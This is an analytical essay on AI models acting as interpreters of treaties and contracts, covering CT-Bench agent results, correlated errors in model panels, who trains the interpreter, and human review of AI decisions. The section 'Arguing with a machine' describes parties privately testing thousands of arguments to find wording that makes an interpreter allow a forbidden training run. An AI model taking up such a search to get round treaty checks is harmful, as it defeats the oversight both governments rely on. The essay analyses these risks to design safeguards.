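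The judge's misreadings don't seem to explain this. Wyse and colleagues found 3 mistakes among the 1,155 moves it approved under plain-English contracts, and each time it had confused a square with one nearby. This count excludes moves it wrongly refused. The agents, however, behaved differently under the two kinds of contract. On these boards they needed four chips from each other in total, and under either contract they covered only about 2.6 squares, so they usually had to make further deals. They proposed 1.4 such deals per game with a plain-English contract, compared with 3.0 with a coded one. They cited the contract as a reason in 94% of their rejections with plain English, against 74% with code. They apparently relied on the plain-English contract for more than it gave them.

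Part of the coded contract's advantage may have come from requiring both agents to approve a clear summary before the contract took effect. A summary in plain English might have helped nearly as much.

The results also varied by model. Compared with no contract, the plain-English contract raised the share of games that both agents finished from 43% to 55% for GPT-4.1, but lowered it from 95% to 62% for LLaMA Maverick. All six models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the contracts might rank differently with newer models. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board. When they ran GPT-4.1 five times, its results varied by ten percentage points with the plain-English contract and by about three at most with coded contracts.

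A bigger limitation is that nothing unforeseen happens in the game. A square is either in the agreement or not, so the judge had to read carefully but never had to work out what the agents would have wanted. The agents also couldn't argue with the judge. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that code may do worse when people can't foresee every outcome. CT-Bench doesn't test those conditions, where an interpreter should be most useful.

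### Arguing with a machine

A government with a copy of the interpreter can privately test thousands of arguments on it, whereas a party that loses before a human judge can't keep trying new arguments on the same judge. Casey and Niblett consider it an advantage that parties can ask the software about any case beforehand, but the same access lets a party search for wording that produces the answer it wants. Suppose one argument in 10,000 would get the interpreter to allow a forbidden training run. A government that tries 20,000 different arguments has an 86% chance of finding at least one that works.

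A party can also undermine the contract with a truthful argument. Suppose the aquarium lets its locked option lapse after the supplier has adapted the unit. It then tells the interpreter that the contract's purpose was to supply an aquarium, that a unit worth 22 is sitting in a warehouse, and that both sides would gain from a sale at 5. All of this is true by then, but a supplier that expects the interpreter to agree won't spend 8 on adapting the unit in the first place. To apply the contract's purpose, the interpreter has to know which wasteful results the parties intended as threats.

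The parties could keep the interpreter on jointly guarded computers, record every question, and let each side answer the other's arguments before the interpreter decides. That would make it much harder for either side to search privately for weaknesses. But a party could also no longer check freely how the interpreter would rule on its own plans, which was part of what the sealed envelopes offered.

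A commitment can still work if the interpreter is somewhat unpredictable. Take the state that gives up something worth 8 in return for a promise worth 15. If it cares only about its average result, it will go first as long as it expects the interpreter to uphold the promise with probability above 8/15, about 53%. But its rival will choose when to challenge the promise and which argument to use. The state should therefore judge the interpreter by how it performs against a determined opponent, which may be far worse than its average performance in tests.

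### One mistake, many cases

If a hundred judges each misread one case in a hundred, their mistakes are scattered and other judges can correct them. A single model deciding every case may repeat the same mistake in all similar cases, so an error about hospital scanners could shut them all down on the same night.

A panel of different models would reduce this risk if the models made different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong in 5% of cases and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the panel is wrong in about 0.7% of cases. But the models may have learned from much the same text. If half of each model's errors come from a shared misconception, the panel is wrong in about 2.7% of cases, and adding more models with the same misconception would hardly help.

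The models should also vote before they see each other's reasoning. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which models that debated a question often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, even when the more capable models were in the majority.

### Who trains the interpreter?

Casey and Niblett think the most important question for the law is who provides the software. They expect independent companies to sell or certify it, and think arbitration services, insurers and platforms such as Uber could too. An insurer that writes the program deciding its own customers' claims has a conflict of interest.

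Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. A developer can influence a model's readings through its training, hidden instructions, or filters on its answers. If an American company trains the interpreter, China will suspect it, and the United States will suspect one trained by a Chinese company. The two governments could choose the interpreter jointly, publish its instructions, and test it together. They could also each nominate one model and agree on a third, as parties to an arbitration often do with a panel of three. If the two nominated models always favoured their own governments, the third would decide every dispute, and both governments would try hardest to influence that one.

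If both governments must approve updates to the interpreter, they must bargain over them as they do over rulesets. If nobody can update it, anyone who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it. The parties can avoid some updates by adding new agreements and tribunal rulings to the documents the model reads. This would let it follow later decisions but would not fix a flaw in its reasoning.

### When the parties disagree about the purpose

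An interpreter can apply an agreement's purpose only if the parties share one. Both governments want hospital scanners to work, so a good model could settle that case in seconds. But when a third state overtakes them, they may find that they signed the cap for different reasons. A government that mainly wanted to prevent an accident would have reason to keep the cap, while one that mainly wanted to avoid falling behind would have reason to lift it. The preamble probably mentions both aims, so a model could argue well for either answer, but it would be making a political choice that neither government had delegated to it.

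People should therefore decide cases of this kind, but they can't review every decision. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a single agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. If a government runs 1,000 agents that each make 100,000 decisions a year, and refers one decision in 1,000 to human reviewers, the reviewers will have 100,000 cases a year. A tribunal could cope only if each ruling settled a large group of similar cases.

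The agents also need a way to recognise new kinds of case. They could refer a case to the tribunal when the models on a panel disagree, when no earlier ruling is similar, or when the answer depends on a fact that only one government claims to know. Models that share a misconception may agree on a wrong answer, so each government should be able to refer cases too. Until the tribunal decides, each kind of computation could follow its usual default, so that hospitals keep running and a government can't lift the cap by referring a case.
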